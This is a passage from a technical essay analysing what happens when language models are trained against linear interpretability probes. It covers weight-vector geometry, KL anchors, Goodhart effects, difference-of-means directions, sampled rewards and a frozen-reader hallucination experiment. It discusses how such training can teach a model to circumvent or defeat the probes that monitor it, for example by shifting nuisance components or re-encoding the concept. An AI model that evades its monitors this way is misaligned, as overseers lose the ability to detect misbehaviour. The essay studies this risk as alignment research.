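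The optimiser also affects the direction in which the hidden state moves. Adam, a standard choice for training language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step, every weight in $W$ therefore changes by about the same amount, so every coordinate of the hidden state moves about equally far, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $w$. Under plain gradient descent, the coordinates with the largest entries in $w$ would move furthest.

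### The missing premise

These premises don't yet show that the concept stays nearly unchanged. The concept's share is small but not zero, so training the network to keep raising the readout will keep raising the concept too. The conclusion needs a fourth premise, that moving the hidden state along the concept's direction hurts the network's performance more than moving it along the nuisance components.

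A simple way to include such a cost is to let training maximise

$$w\cdot\Delta h - \tfrac12\,\Delta h^\top C\,\Delta h,$$

where the matrix $C$ sets the price of movement in each direction. Setting the gradient to zero gives $C\,\Delta h = w$, and so

$$\Delta h = C^{-1}w.$$

With a hinge loss, training only has to raise the readout by a fixed amount, and the change that does this with the smallest penalty points in the same direction. If $C$ is diagonal, each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight divided by its penalty, $w_i/C_i$, and contributes to the gain in proportion to $w_i^2/C_i$. When all the penalties are equal, this reduces to the squared-cosine rule.

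Suppose the penalty on movement is 10 in the concept's coordinate and 1 in each of the others. The hidden state then moves along $(0.72, -13.9, 9.6)$. The three coordinates contribute about 5, 193 and 92 to the gain, so the concept's share is 2%. When the readout has crossed the gap between the classes, the concept has covered 4% of the distance.

The table compares this case with the movements described above. Its last column gives the fraction of the gap the concept has covered when the readout has covered all of it.

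| Movement of the hidden state | Concept's share of gain | Suppressor's share | Correlate's share | Gap covered by concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along $w$ | 15% | 57% | 27% | 35% |
| Equal distance in each coordinate (first Adam step) | 24% | 45% | 31% | 54% |
| Along the difference of means (idealised earlier layer) | 44% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Along $C^{-1}w$, with costs 10, 1, 1 | 2% | 66% | 32% | 4% |

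The same probe weights are compatible with anything from almost no change in the concept to a complete change. If the costs were reversed to 1, 10 and 10, for example, the concept would supply 65% of the gain. Premise 1 therefore supports the argument less than it first appears to. A badly tilted weight vector makes the failure possible, but its severity depends on $C$.

The argument is strongest when movement along some nuisance direction carries no penalty. The network can then raise the readout indefinitely along that direction, so no finite movement is optimal. The concept's coordinate still stops at its weight divided by its penalty, which is 0.72 in the example, a move of only 36% of the way from one class mean to the other.

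Steering experiments have a similar problem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a stronger push along a direction changes more than the target concept, and it compares directions with the side effect held fixed. Fixing the side effect constrains the push much as a limit on $\Delta h^\top C\,\Delta h$ would.

### How an anchor could create the cost

To keep the model close to its original behaviour, Libon and colleagues use an anchor, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have departed from those of the original. For a small movement of the hidden state, with the later layers unchanged, the divergence is approximately

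$$\tfrac12\,\Delta h^\top F\,\Delta h,$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction. If the anchor has weight $\beta$, it adds $\beta F$ to the cost matrix. Directions that strongly affect the model's output become expensive, and directions that the later layers ignore stay cheap.

This could produce the unequal penalties on which the argument depends. Assume that only the concept's coordinate affects the output, with a sensitivity of 9, and that other limits on training add a penalty of 1 in every coordinate. With $\beta = 1$, the penalties are 10, 1 and 1. Raising $\beta$ to 10 changes them to 91, 1 and 1, and the concept's share falls to 0.2%. A developer who strengthens the anchor to protect the model's abilities would therefore make the training signal less effective at changing the concept.

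However, the anchor has this effect only on the kind of input it is computed on. Libon and colleagues compute theirs on ordinary, harmless instructions, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for writing differently in response to harmful ones. The penalty rises only if the change also affects responses to harmless instructions. Early in training this spillover may be large, since updates move all similar inputs together. Later the network could learn to shift its hidden states on harmful prompts alone, and the anchor would no longer limit the shift.

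Changing the nuisance components may also incur a large penalty. A correlate such as the tone or length of an answer is visible in the text, so an anchor on outputs penalises changes to it. Much of what a probe treats as noise is ordinary content, as with the "happy" feature that interferes with reading "cat", and changing that content disturbs the output if later layers use it. The fourth premise is most plausible for directions that vary little and that later layers ignore.

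The task can also favour keeping a concept that the probe penalises. In the number puzzles of Fel and colleagues, opening the forbidden file helped the model earn the task reward, so giving up that behaviour reduced the reward, while changing an unrelated feature would not. In their linear model, just after an intervention removes a feature, the network starts rebuilding its use of that feature at a rate proportional to how much the feature helps predict the label. When the task rewards an unwanted concept, it therefore continually favours satisfying the probe without giving up the concept.

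### Whether the shares depend on the units

One objection is that the shares seem to depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If a researcher records the suppressor in units one tenth the size, its values become ten times as large and its weight shrinks from −13.9 to −1.39. The probe still gives every example the same score, but the squared weights are now 52, 1.9 and 92, so the suppressor's share appears to drop from 57% to 1% and the concept's to rise from 15% to 36%.

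The mistake is to square the new weight. Changing the units of the axis does not affect the network's update. If a step lowered the suppressor by 13.9 of the old units, it lowered it by 139 of the new ones, and the contribution to the readout is $1.39 \times 139 \approx 193$, as before. In general, a coordinate contributes its weight times its movement, and this product is the same in any units. The ratio $w_i^2/C_i$ is also unchanged, because multiplying a coordinate by 10 divides its weight $w_i$ by 10 and its entry $C_i$ in the cost matrix by 100.

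The objection does show that the squared cosine is meaningful only in coordinates where the network's updates are steps along $w$. For plain gradient descent on the last linear layer, those coordinates are the network's own activations. A researcher who standardises the coordinates before fitting, as Wehner and Fritz did, must convert the weights back before computing a cosine. In the example, skipping this conversion would make the concept's share appear to be 43% instead of 15%.

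If the network itself represented the suppressor on a scale ten times as large, its gradient steps would differ and the suppressor's share would be 1%. The shares therefore depend on the particular network and how it is trained, and the data's correlations alone don't determine them.

### Causal Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In the causal version, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so intervening on the proxy can leave the goal unchanged. For example, holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

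A probe's readout is a proxy of this kind. The concept affects the hidden state, which determines the readout, but changing the readout is not guaranteed to change the concept. In the worked example, selecting existing examples with a positive readout nearly always yields the concept, since the full filter makes errors on just 0.0025% of them. But intervening on an existing example, by moving it along $w$ to raise its readout, yields about a third of the concept, or almost none if the concept is hard to move.

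The movement also takes the hidden state far from both classes. After the readout has crossed the gap, the average example without the concept is 9.7 units from its starting point and still 5.4 units from the average example with the concept, with distances measured in units of within-class variation. The probe's training data contain almost no examples that far from both class means, so they provide no evidence about what a high score means there. This is extremal Goodhart, a second form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where the correlation held.

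### The general warnings

Warnings against training on interpretability tools predate most of the experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a well-known one in 2022, which also appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He summarized it as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

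The two parts of this warning correspond loosely to the two terms in the equation for the readout, one from the concept and one from everything else. Yudkowsky does not estimate how large either contribution is, but for a linear probe, the calculation with $w$ and $C$ at least shows what their sizes depend on.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the tools used to analyse that method. Mowshowitz reasons that developers rely on those tools to detect misbehaviour, and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Losing the monitor is a separate harm from failing to change the concept, and could occur even if training did improve the model's behaviour.

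*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, restates the warning in terms of natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that interpretability tools detect, further training produces new ones, and over many rounds the bad behaviours that remain are those the tools don't detect. This argument does not require a gradient through the score, but the calculation along $w$ does, because with sampled reward the score only affects which texts the model tends to write.

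*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the warnings against such training for language models trained in the straightforward way. It allows an exception for interpretability tools thorough enough to catch every problematic thought, but considers such tools unlikely to be achieved. A linear probe falls far short of that standard because it constrains only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

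These warnings are broader than the argument about nuisance components because they would apply even to a perfect weight vector. If $w$ pointed exactly along $d$, the network could still satisfy the probe objective by encoding the concept in another direction. Fel and colleagues call this and similar outcomes circumvention. They avoid the more common term "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal, whereas in their account the gradient follows whichever route keeps lowering the loss.

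The two mechanisms should affect the hidden states differently. If training raised the readout along nuisance components, the concept's direction $d$ and the separation along it between examples with and without the concept should be roughly unchanged. If the network moved the concept instead, the direction of the difference of means should have changed, and a refitted probe might have to point in a new direction to detect the concept. Both can happen in the same run, and in both cases the original probe's score improves without a matching change in what the model does.

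## The case that a better choice of direction removes most of the problem

If nuisance components in the probe's weight vector let the readout rise without the concept, one remedy is to score hidden states along a direction with fewer of them. Fel and colleagues recommend using the filter to detect a concept and the pattern to specify, in a training objective, which concept the network should avoid or ignore. They estimate the pattern by the difference of means.

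### Why a constraint should follow the pattern

Suppose a network's output should not depend on a concept, and the layers after the hidden state $h$ are linear, so the output is $u\cdot h$ plus a constant. When the concept changes by $\delta$, the hidden state moves by $\delta d$ and the output by $\delta\,(u\cdot d)$. The output is therefore independent of the concept exactly when $u\cdot d = 0$. Constraining the output weights along the filter instead, by requiring $u\cdot w = 0$, does not ensure this independence. In the worked example, output weights of $(1, 0.52, 0)$ satisfy that constraint, because $7.2 - 0.52\times 13.9 \approx 0$, yet the output still changes by one unit for every unit of the concept.

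A similar argument applies to deleting a concept from the hidden state. Fel and colleagues show that subtracting a component along a single direction removes all linearly readable information about the concept only if that direction is the pattern. Subtracting the component along the filter stops one probe from detecting the concept, but a new linear probe can recover it from what remains. LEACE, an established erasure method, measures the amount of the concept with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

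Results from language models fit this account. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to separate factual from hallucinated answers in three models and three datasets. Logistic probes without a penalty reached an average AUROC of 0.93, which fell to chance (0.50) once they removed the difference of means from the hidden states. However, the difference of means reached only 0.83 when used as a detector, compared with 0.95 for a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights.

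### A dial from the filter to the pattern

The filter and the difference of means are two settings of one dial. For a direction $v$ of length 1, let $V(v) = v^\top\Sigma v$ be the variance of the hidden state along $v$. The squared correlation between the readout $v\cdot h$ and the concept label is then

$$R^2(v) = \frac{(v\cdot m)^2}{V(v)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R^2(v)\,V(v) = (v\cdot m)^2.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $v$ points along $m$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This proves Fel and colleagues' proposition that the difference of means maximises predictivity times variance. The factor $V(v)$ lowers this product for the low-variance directions that a least-squares probe may choose.

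The dial sets how much the variance counts:

$$J_\gamma(v) = R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the best direction is Fisher's discriminant, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the difference of means. As $\gamma$ grows further, it approaches the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, which ignores the labels. *Continuum Regression* (Stone and Brooks, 1990) introduced this family for prediction problems with many variables and little data, such as estimating the protein content of flour from up to 700 infrared measurements on 25 samples. Stone and Brooks chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation. They noted that the result depends on the units of the variables except at $\gamma = 0$, the least-squares end, so standardising the coordinates first changes the difference-of-means readout.

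Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, showed that with two classes, under a mild condition, every direction on the continuum has the form $(\Sigma + \alpha I)^{-1}m$. The directions from Fisher's to the difference of means are those of the penalised probes described earlier, so penalising a probe's weights already selects a direction from this continuum.

In the worked example, the dial gives the following directions. The last three columns show how each direction's squared length is divided. When the hidden state moves along that direction, the gain divides in the same proportions.

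| Direction | $\gamma$ | Concept | Suppressor | Correlate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0 | 15% | 57% | 27% |
| Filter with penalty 0.1 | 0.07 | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Filter with penalty 1 | 0.34 | 26% | 4% | 70% |
| Difference of means | 1 | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| First principal component | ∞ | 74% | 3% | 23% |

The correlate's share is larger at moderate penalties than at either the filter or the difference of means. The principal component does well in this example only because the concept's coordinate happens to have the largest variance. If the correlate varied more, moving $\gamma$ past 1 would favour the correlate.

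### The Waterbirds test

Fel and colleagues tested the dial on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a classifier must distinguish landbirds from waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, all 2,066 training images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. The test set shows 256 other birds on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. A classifier that used only the background would score zero.

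They took hidden states with 384 entries from a frozen DINOv2, an image network from Meta, and trained either a linear output layer or a small nonlinear one on them. A penalty discouraged the output from relying on the background. For each image, the penalty multiplied the output's sensitivity along a background direction $v$ by the hidden state's component along $v$, and squared the product. Only the choice of $v$ differed between runs.

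Worst-group accuracy was about 90% for both kinds of output layer when $v$ was the difference of means, and about 80% when $v$ came from a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images. When $\gamma$ was varied, the Fisher end of the range did worst, at about 61% for the linear output layer and 63% for the nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as $\gamma$ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell again as the direction turned toward the principal component. Near $\gamma = 1.5$, the nonlinear layer did about 1.5 points better than with the difference of means, and the linear layer did no better. The difference of means is one point on a broad plateau, and Fel and colleagues prefer it because it has a simple formula.

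Part of the filter's disadvantage may come from a weaker penalty. For a linear output layer, the average penalty is proportional to $V(v)\,(u\cdot v)^2$, so it is weaker along a direction with little variance. In the comparison with the logistic probe, Fel and colleagues used the same strength setting for both directions. In the worked example, the variance is 0.85 along the filter and 2.54 along the difference of means, which would make the penalty along the filter about a third as strong. Raising the strength would narrow that gap, but even an infinitely strong penalty along the filter would allow output weights like $(1, 0.52, 0)$.

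An earlier test by Pahde and colleagues gave less uniform results. They fine-tuned three image classifiers with a similar penalty to stop them from relying on artefacts in medical images. Before fine-tuning, an attribution method assigned 62% of VGG-16's prediction to the region of an inserted timestamp. This fell to 26% with the difference of means and to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of probe. In the other two networks, the choice of direction made almost no difference to this measure. In ResNet-18, one of these two, the logistic probe gave better accuracy than the difference of means on X-rays with altered brightness, 74% against 67%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the artefact's direction.

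All these experiments penalised a network's reliance on a concept rather than training it to raise a score, and in the test of the dial the hidden states could not change. The results are good evidence about which direction represents the background, but they don't show what changes when a network is optimised along that direction.

When Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 itself, its hidden states changed, so a direction that was correct at first did not stay correct. A penalty along the original difference of means improved worst-group accuracy, but the network began to encode the background along a different direction. Recomputing the difference of means from the paired images every 50 steps tracked this change, and accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. When they updated it only every 5,000 steps, the network came to rely on the background again after each update.

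### Raising a score along the difference of means

In the worked example, following the recommendation would give the readout $m\cdot h$, whose gradient is $m$. A step along $m$ that raises this readout by the whole gap between the classes moves the hidden state by $2m$. This takes the average example without the concept to the average example with it, so the concept changes completely. With the filter, the average example covered only 35% of that distance.

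This result assumes that all movements are penalised equally. With the earlier penalties of 10 on the concept's coordinate and 1 on the others, the hidden state moves along $(0.1, 0, 0.96)$, and the concept covers 19% of the distance. That is better than the filter's 4%, but the correlate now accounts for 90% of the gain. The table also covers the case where the researcher has balanced the data so that the correlate no longer follows the concept.

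| Readout | Data used to estimate it | Gap covered by concept, equal costs | Gap covered by concept, costs 10, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | with correlate | 35% | 4% |
| Filter | balanced | 21% | 3% |
| Difference of means | with correlate | 100% | 19% |
| Difference of means | balanced | 100% | 100% |

When the concept is hard to move, neither balancing the data nor switching to the difference of means is enough alone, because each leaves weight on one kind of nuisance component. Doing both leaves weight only on the concept's coordinate, so the probe's score can rise only if that coordinate does.

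However, in the table any rise in $z_1$ counts as a change in the concept, and the noise source $n$ also raises $z_1$. The filter has a suppressor weight to cancel this noise, and the difference of means does not. On the unbalanced data, raising $n$ by 3.8 standard deviations moves the difference-of-means score across its whole gap with no change in the concept. Moving the filter's score across its gap this way would take a rise of 118 standard deviations. But lowering $z_2$ alone by 2.4 units also moves the filter's score across its gap, and this has no effect on the difference-of-means score.

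The safer direction therefore depends on what training can change. If training can move the suppressor separately from the noise it normally tracks, the filter is less safe. The difference of means should in theory be less safe if training can only produce new combinations of ordinary content, as when a frozen reader scores rewritten text. The evidence so far does not support the second prediction, since the difference of means did better than fitted probes when Fel and colleagues used a frozen reader to reward harmless answers.

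### What contrast sets can and cannot remove

The last row of the table requires data in which the concept varies independently of everything else, as in the 64 matched pairs of bird images. These pairs serve as the contrast set, and the direction comes only from them, so they work even though bird and background are perfectly correlated in the training images.

Partial balancing also reduces the correlate's share of the difference of means. If the concept and correlate directions are orthogonal and equal in length, that share is $\kappa^2/(1+\kappa^2)$. In the worked example, $\kappa$ is 0.96 and the share is 48%. Halving $\kappa$ reduces it to 19%.

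Often no matched pair exists. Fel and colleagues also studied a classifier for collapsed lungs that could rely on the chest drain used as treatment. They could not X-ray the same patient with and without a drain, so they took 600 X-rays, 150 for each combination of disease and drain. Balancing the groups removes the disease from the drain direction, but not features that nobody balanced. An AI agent that inspected the network's features also flagged electrode leads, image borders and printed text as possible shortcuts.

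On the X-rays, the researchers got better results when they penalised a space of eight directions instead of one, whether annotations or the agent supplied the pairs. Drains enter from different sides and follow different paths, so one average displacement may not describe them all. The difference of means is the right direction only for a concept that always moves the hidden state the same way.

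Pairs of texts have a further difficulty. Changing the concept means changing words, and no set of pairs can separate a concept from a feature that changes every time the concept does. To find a direction for sycophancy, here the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects, Fel and colleagues compared several contrast sets. One paired replies containing only an answer letter. Another added a phrase of apology or disagreement, and they chose this set because steering with its direction changed the model's behaviour most. They then had a language model describe the tokens on which each direction scored highest. For the chosen direction, the descriptions mentioned agreement only in the first eight layers, where the direction responded to the opening words of the replies used to construct it. In later layers, the descriptions were mostly about formatting and boilerplate. The pairs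 had cancelled out the question and the topic but made the wording of an apology part of the pattern.

Researchers can also try to correct the direction after fitting it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses photographs of faces in which beards and neckties often occur together, so the two concepts get similar directions. It adjusts the directions until they are nearly orthogonal, and reports that steering with one then affects the other less. This helps if the directions are similar only because the concepts occur together in the photographs. If the network represents the two concepts along overlapping directions, forcing them apart removes part of each concept's true direction, and the photographs alone may not show which case applies.

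### Why a pattern may fail on other data

In the formula $m = d + \kappa q$, the factor $\kappa$ depends on the examples. A correlate that accompanies the concept in one dataset may be absent from another or accompany the concept's opposite, so the difference of means $m$ can change even if the network represents the concept the same way. The concept's direction $d$ may also differ between contexts.

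Lee and colleagues found that the difference-of-means directions for hallucination in two datasets were nearly orthogonal. Each dataset may contain a different kind of hallucination with its own direction, or each direction may consist largely of features specific to its dataset. Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation, based on a comparison of directions within and between datasets. Under either explanation, training to lower the score along one dataset's direction would put almost no direct pressure on the score along the other's.

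The loss can also be partial. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) estimated a direction for the authority of a prompt in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once from questions about colours and once from questions about materials. Each direction still had some effect on the other task, but directions learned on the task itself closed more of the behavioural gap that the intervention targeted. The difference was 0.52 of the gap for colours and 0.49 for materials.

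Even on a single distribution, the difference of means is an estimate and has sampling error. Jung shows that when there are far more coordinates than examples, estimated directions can classify well without converging to their true values, so good accuracy does not confirm that the direction is right. Matched pairs reduce this error because subtracting one member from the other removes whatever they share. But the reduction applies only to the kind of text in the pairs, and a language model trained against the score will start to write a different kind.

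## The case that the training procedure decides what moves

The third position is that nuisance components in a weight vector are dangerous mainly when training differentiates the score, because the hidden state can then move in ways that no ordinary text would produce. If the score only rates finished texts, the model has to write something different to raise it. In their summary of the hallucination project, Prasad and colleagues argue that because no gradient passes through probes on a frozen copy, the model learns to produce tokens that score well rather than hidden states that fool the probes.

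### How a sampled reward changes the outputs

Gradient through the score moves the hidden state of a given text, whereas a sampled reward with a frozen reader changes only how often the model writes that text. To see which texts become more common, suppose training chooses a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for text $y$ and $\pi_0$ is the original model. Here $\beta$ measures how hard training optimises. It is the inverse of the weight on the KL penalty, whereas $\beta$ stood for that weight itself in the discussion of anchors.

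*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that exactly one policy maximises this objective:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]}.$$

The objective equals a constant minus $\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, where the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$. Physicists call the exponential form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published in 2005 and 2007.

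Now let $u$ be any quantity that varies between texts, such as length or the amount of the concept. For small $\beta$, $e^{\beta r}$ is about $1+\beta r$, so the new average of $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[u] \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[u] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_0[ur]}{1+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_0[r]} \approx \mathbb{E}_0[u] + \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(u,r).$$

The average of $u$ shifts by $\beta$ times the covariance of $u$ with the reward, measured over texts that the original model writes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, along with an exact version for any $\beta$ that uses the covariance of $u$ with $e^{\beta r}$. They use the result to explain why training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs, which happens if agreement already goes with higher reward among the original model's answers.

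They do not apply the result to probes, but the derivation takes only one more step. Let $u$ be each coordinate of the reader's hidden state in turn, and let the reward be the readout $w\cdot h + b$. The average hidden state then shifts by

$$\Delta \bar h \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,\,w\cdot h) = \beta\,\Sigma_\pi w,$$

where $\Sigma_\pi$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states across the model's own outputs. If these outputs have the same statistics as the probe's training data, $\Sigma_\pi w$ points along the pattern, by the relation that Haufe and colleagues proved. For a least-squares probe, that is the difference of means. A suppressor has no mean difference, so its average does not change. Training on the filter as a sampled reward therefore moves the average hidden state along the pattern, even though the probe's weights point elsewhere.

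The two procedures also treat uniform shifts differently. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves $\pi_\beta$ unchanged, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator, so a sampled reward does not favour a shift that moves all hidden states equally. Fel and colleagues standardised scores within each group of 32 attempts, which removed such shifts even where the changing policy was also the reader. A uniform shift can lower a hinge loss, which falls to zero once every hidden state has crossed the boundary.

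### The worked example with a sampled reward

Suppose the concept $c$, the correlate $g$ and the noise source $n$ vary independently in the policy's outputs, each with variance 1, and the small noise terms are as before. The correlate followed the concept in the probe's training data, but the policy can vary the two separately. With $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ for the small noise terms, the readout of the original filter is

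$$r = 7.2\,(c+n+\epsilon_1) - 13.9\,(0.5\,n+\epsilon_2) + 9.6\,g.$$

The probe score's covariance is 7.2 with $c$, 9.6 with $g$, and $7.22-6.94 = 0.28$ with $n$. To first order, training therefore raises $c$ by $7.2\beta$, $g$ by $9.6\beta$ and $n$ by only $0.28\beta$. The suppressor's coordinate, $z_2 = 0.5n+\epsilon_2$, does not move, because the rise in $n$ lifts it by $0.14\beta$ and $\epsilon_2$ falls by the same amount.

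A gradient step along $w$ would have moved the suppressor more than either of the other two coordinates. The sampled reward removes that movement but does not favour the concept over the correlate. The correlate accounts for 61% of the gain in the readout and the concept for 34%.

A correlate does more harm when the policy can separate it from the concept. If the two were as closely correlated in the policy's outputs as in the probe's training data, $c$ would rise by $16.4\beta$ and $g$ by $16.7\beta$, because selecting texts for the correlate would also select for the concept. A harmfulness probe that partly detects an aggressive tone might work well on a model whose harmful answers are always aggressive, but it would work less well on one that can give the same answers politely.

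The sampled reward also changes which probe is preferable. The table below shows, to first order, where the gain in the readout comes from when the policy varies all three quantities independently.

| Readout | Data used to fit it | Concept | Correlate | Noise source $n$ | Small noise terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | with correlate | 34% | 61% | 0% | 5% |
| Filter | balanced | 88% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
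| Difference of means | with correlate | 33% | 31% | 33% | 3% |
| Difference of means | balanced | 48% | 0% | 48% | 5% |

Both training procedures need balanced data to deal with the correlate, but the best choice of weight vector depends on the procedure. When the gradient passes through the score, the difference of means works best. When the score is a sampled reward, the filter works better because it still cancels $n$, whereas under the difference of means the policy gains as much from $n$ as from the concept.

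### Where the derivation stops holding

The suppressor stays unchanged only if the noise in the policy's outputs has the same structure as in the probe's training data. Suppose the policy produces a different kind of text, in which $z_2$ varies as much as before but its covariance with $z_1$ is half as large. The cancellation is then incomplete, and $n$ rises by $3.75\beta$ instead of $0.3\beta$. The readout gains exactly as much from $n$ and the suppressor's own noise as from the concept. This could easily happen when a probe is fitted on one dataset and used to reward answers to another kind of prompt.

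The shift in the concept also depends on how much the concept varies in the policy's outputs. For a yes-or-no property that appears in a fraction $p$ of outputs, Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If only 1% of outputs in the example had the concept, its first-order rise would drop from $7.2\beta$ to about $0.3\beta$, while the correlate would still rise by $9.6\beta$. The concept would then supply 2% of the gain, the same share as in the gradient calculation where the concept was ten times as hard to move as anything else. Training on a sampled reward can therefore fail in the way the first position predicts, because the concept is rare rather than because it is hard to move. This matters in practice because developers often want to train a model out of something it does nearly every time, which leaves few good answers to reinforce.

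For larger $\beta$, the covariance has to be measured again as the policy changes. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes a proof that the average reward under $\pi_\beta$ grows with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the reward's variance under $\pi_\beta$ itself, not under the original model. The same calculation for another quantity gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(u,r).$$

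So the average hidden state starts out along the pattern, but its later direction depends on what still varies in the policy's outputs.

In the example, $c$, $g$ and $n$ are independent, so the exponential weighting acts on each separately, and the exact average of $c$ is $\tanh(7.2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 0.62, a little below the first-order estimate of 0.72. At $\beta = 0.5$ it exceeds 0.99, so nearly every output has the concept and little variation remains to select from. If the correlate is normally distributed, it has risen by 4.8 standard deviations by then and keeps rising at the same rate, so almost all further reward comes from it. If the concept starts in 1% of outputs, it reaches half of them at $\beta \approx 0.32$, when the correlate has already risen by 3.1 standard deviations. The concept changes in both cases, but text with such extreme values of the correlate may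 be useless for other reasons.

Shapira and colleagues point out that rare texts with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every text with the concept scores 1, while texts without it score 0, except for 1% of them that score 10. Texts with the concept have a higher average score, 1 against 0.1, so mild optimisation makes the concept more common. But at $\beta = 0.5$ the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ is 1.65 for texts with the concept and 2.47 for those without it, so the concept becomes rarer than in the original model. A probe is most likely to give such misleading scores on text unlike its training data, and even a large validation set may contain no such text.

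A further idealisation is that training can adjust the probability of each text separately. Real updates change shared weights, so making one text more likely also changes the probabilities of other texts and the policy's hidden states. If the probe is applied to those hidden states, the score of an unchanged text can drift. Unlike an update that takes the gradient through the score, this one has no term that directly rewards such drift, but nothing prevents it.

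Selecting high-scoring actions can fail even when nobody trains the network. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a simulator test with Octo-Base, a robot-control model. The reward came from sparse autoencoder features that were associated with success in a small pilot. A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers sampled several candidate actions at each point and executed the one with the highest reward. The chosen actions scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, no better than with random choices or with a reward from random features. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate, and the features were not fitted probes. Still, the result suggests that blocking the gradient does not by itself make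 a score safe to maximise.

### Training with a frozen reader

Prasad and colleagues make the most detailed case for a frozen reader. They rely partly on a principle from Goodfire's research programme, that interpretability methods often fail in training when they work against what gradient descent is otherwise teaching the model. With a frozen reader, the policy can change its own hidden states in any way and is rewarded only for text that scores well.

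The questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 that need long factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. One probe marks the spans in an answer that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim looks false, the policy is prompted separately to choose whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage accordingly. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score this passage from the frozen model's hidden states.

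The reward multiplies the probe score by two ratings that the original model gives in words, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Another term keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, since retractions are easier to learn. In terms of the covariance formula, the ratings make the reward less correlated with garbled or off-topic text that the probes score highly. They do not protect against a correlate that can appear in legible, on-topic text, such as a confident tone.

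The trained policy made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when probes monitored each answer and chose the best of 32 sampled passages. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts. Only 10 percentage points come from the policy's own answers. Another 35 come from inserting retractions and corrections as the model writes, which reduces errors in the rest of the answer, and the last 13 come from the errors that the inserted passages repair. Much of the 35-point part does not require training, since inserting passages written by the original model already gave a reduction of 24.9 points there.

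Several checks provide evidence against simple forms of cheating. The trained policy made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

Another experiment comes close to measuring the covariance the argument depends on. Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 passages per false claim from the untrained model and picked among them by probe score. The share of picked passages that Gemini judged successful grew with the number of samples. At 256 samples, it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they picked by the model's own ratings of its passages from 1 to 10. So among passages the untrained model writes, a higher probe score goes with a better chance of success, at least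 as judged by Gemini.

That standard is also the evaluation's weak point, because Prasad and colleagues graded the results with the same prompts and tools they used to label the probes' training data, though they audited many of the judgments by hand. If the trained policy had learned phrasing that the probes overrate but Gemini does not, the evaluation would have exposed it. But if Gemini overrates a certain kind of phrasing, the probes learn to reward it, training makes it more common, and the evaluation counts it as a success.

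In their summary, Prasad and colleagues explain the result by saying that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. With a frozen reader, however, changing representations alone does not increase the reward, so the relevant question is whether it is easier to write a good retraction or correction or to write text that the probe merely scores as one. The honest option is easy in this task, because a good retraction requires only naming the doubtful claim and admitting uncertainty. Other tasks may not have such an easy honest way to get the reward.

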